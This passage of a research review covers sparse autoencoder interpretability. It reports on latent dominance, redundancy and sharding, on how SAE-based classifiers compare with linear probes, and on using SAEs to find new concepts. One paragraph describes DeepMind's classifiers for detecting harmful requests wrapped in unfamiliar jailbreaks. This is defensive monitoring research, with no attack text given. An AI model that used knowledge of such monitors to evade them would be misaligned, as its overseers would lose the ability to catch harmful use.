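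The researchers then grouped latents by dominance, their average share of the activation strength on an input. The model ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but it remained when the researchers compared latents that fired equally often. Matryoshka SAEs also showed a gap, of 4.0 percentage points, which was somewhat smaller than BatchTopK's.

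Dominant latents were also more redundant. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent, where near-duplicates are latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. Some of these pairs have similar directions but fire in different contexts, which the paper calls feature sharding. In a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" 316 times in the sample and another fired on possessive words such as "whose" 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the activations made "aim" more likely as the next word by a similar amount.

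Sharding, where one feature is split across several latents, doesn't raise L0 or reconstruction error, because usually only one of those latents fires at a time. Among pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired mostly in different places, and in another 15.3% one latent fired mostly where the other did. These pairs may still be legitimate separate features if the language model itself represents the two contexts differently.

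### Are latents better than ordinary probes?

Practical tasks let researchers compare SAEs with the best alternative method, not just with other SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B to answer questions such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each of the 113 datasets, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression. They then repeated the selection with SAE-based classifiers included. If SAEs offered something extra, including them should have improved results on the test data.

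With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE-based classifier for 14 datasets, but average performance fell slightly. Making the data scarce or unbalanced did not help SAEs. In a direct comparison on mislabeled data, SAEs did no better than logistic regression.

SAE-based classifiers often performed worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts. The latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one.

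The choice of baseline also mattered. SAE-based classifiers won on 19.6% of 60 datasets when they could use every token in a text and ordinary classifiers could use only the last one. This fell to 8.7% after the researchers gave the ordinary classifiers a good way to combine tokens.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result with classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They tested the classifiers on requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. A linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999. Classifiers that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Those that used about 20 could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests.

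Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction left out some information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activations lost 0.002 in AUC on familiar kinds of request but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. So reconstruction error can matter in practice, even though reducing it doesn't guarantee better latents.

Smith and colleagues also tried adapting SAEs to chat data by training new ones from scratch, fine-tuning existing ones, and resetting some latents before fine-tuning. Using chat data closed about half the gap between single latents and the linear probe, but the choice of method made little difference. The experiments didn't vary the architecture, so they don't show whether a Matryoshka SAE would have done better. The team made SAE research a lower priority and advised others to spend much less effort on improving the frontier and more on specific faults.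 They named Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example of such work.

### Finding concepts nobody has specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that SAEs should not be expected to have an advantage in probing and steering, where researchers already know the concept they want. A probe can learn that concept directly from labelled examples, using the full activation, whereas an SAE works from a reconstruction that contains less information. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified.

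Peng and colleagues' main example is a method for generating hypotheses from text. The method trains an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selects the latents that best predict how many readers click, and uses a language model to describe them. They report that it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and that human raters found them more helpful. Another example is a study of how a language model writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

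A latent can also be useful for discovery despite some faults that would make it a poor detector. If a latent misses half the headlines about protests, a researcher can still recognise the concept, label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. Absorption would therefore do less damage here than in a monitor that relies on one latent. Composite latents could still be misleading, because they might suggest that a combination of concepts affects the outcome when only one does.

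It is less certain that discovery requires an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. They also found that AI-written texts in another dataset ended in a full stop more often than human ones, so a classifier could succeed by detecting punctuation. In both cases, they later got the same insight from an ordinary logistic regression. Direct comparisons support Peng and colleagues on hypothesis generation, though their co-author Movva also led the study that introduced the method. Their examples don't compare SAE architectures, so it is unclear whether the designs that score best on SAEBench also lead to more discoveries.
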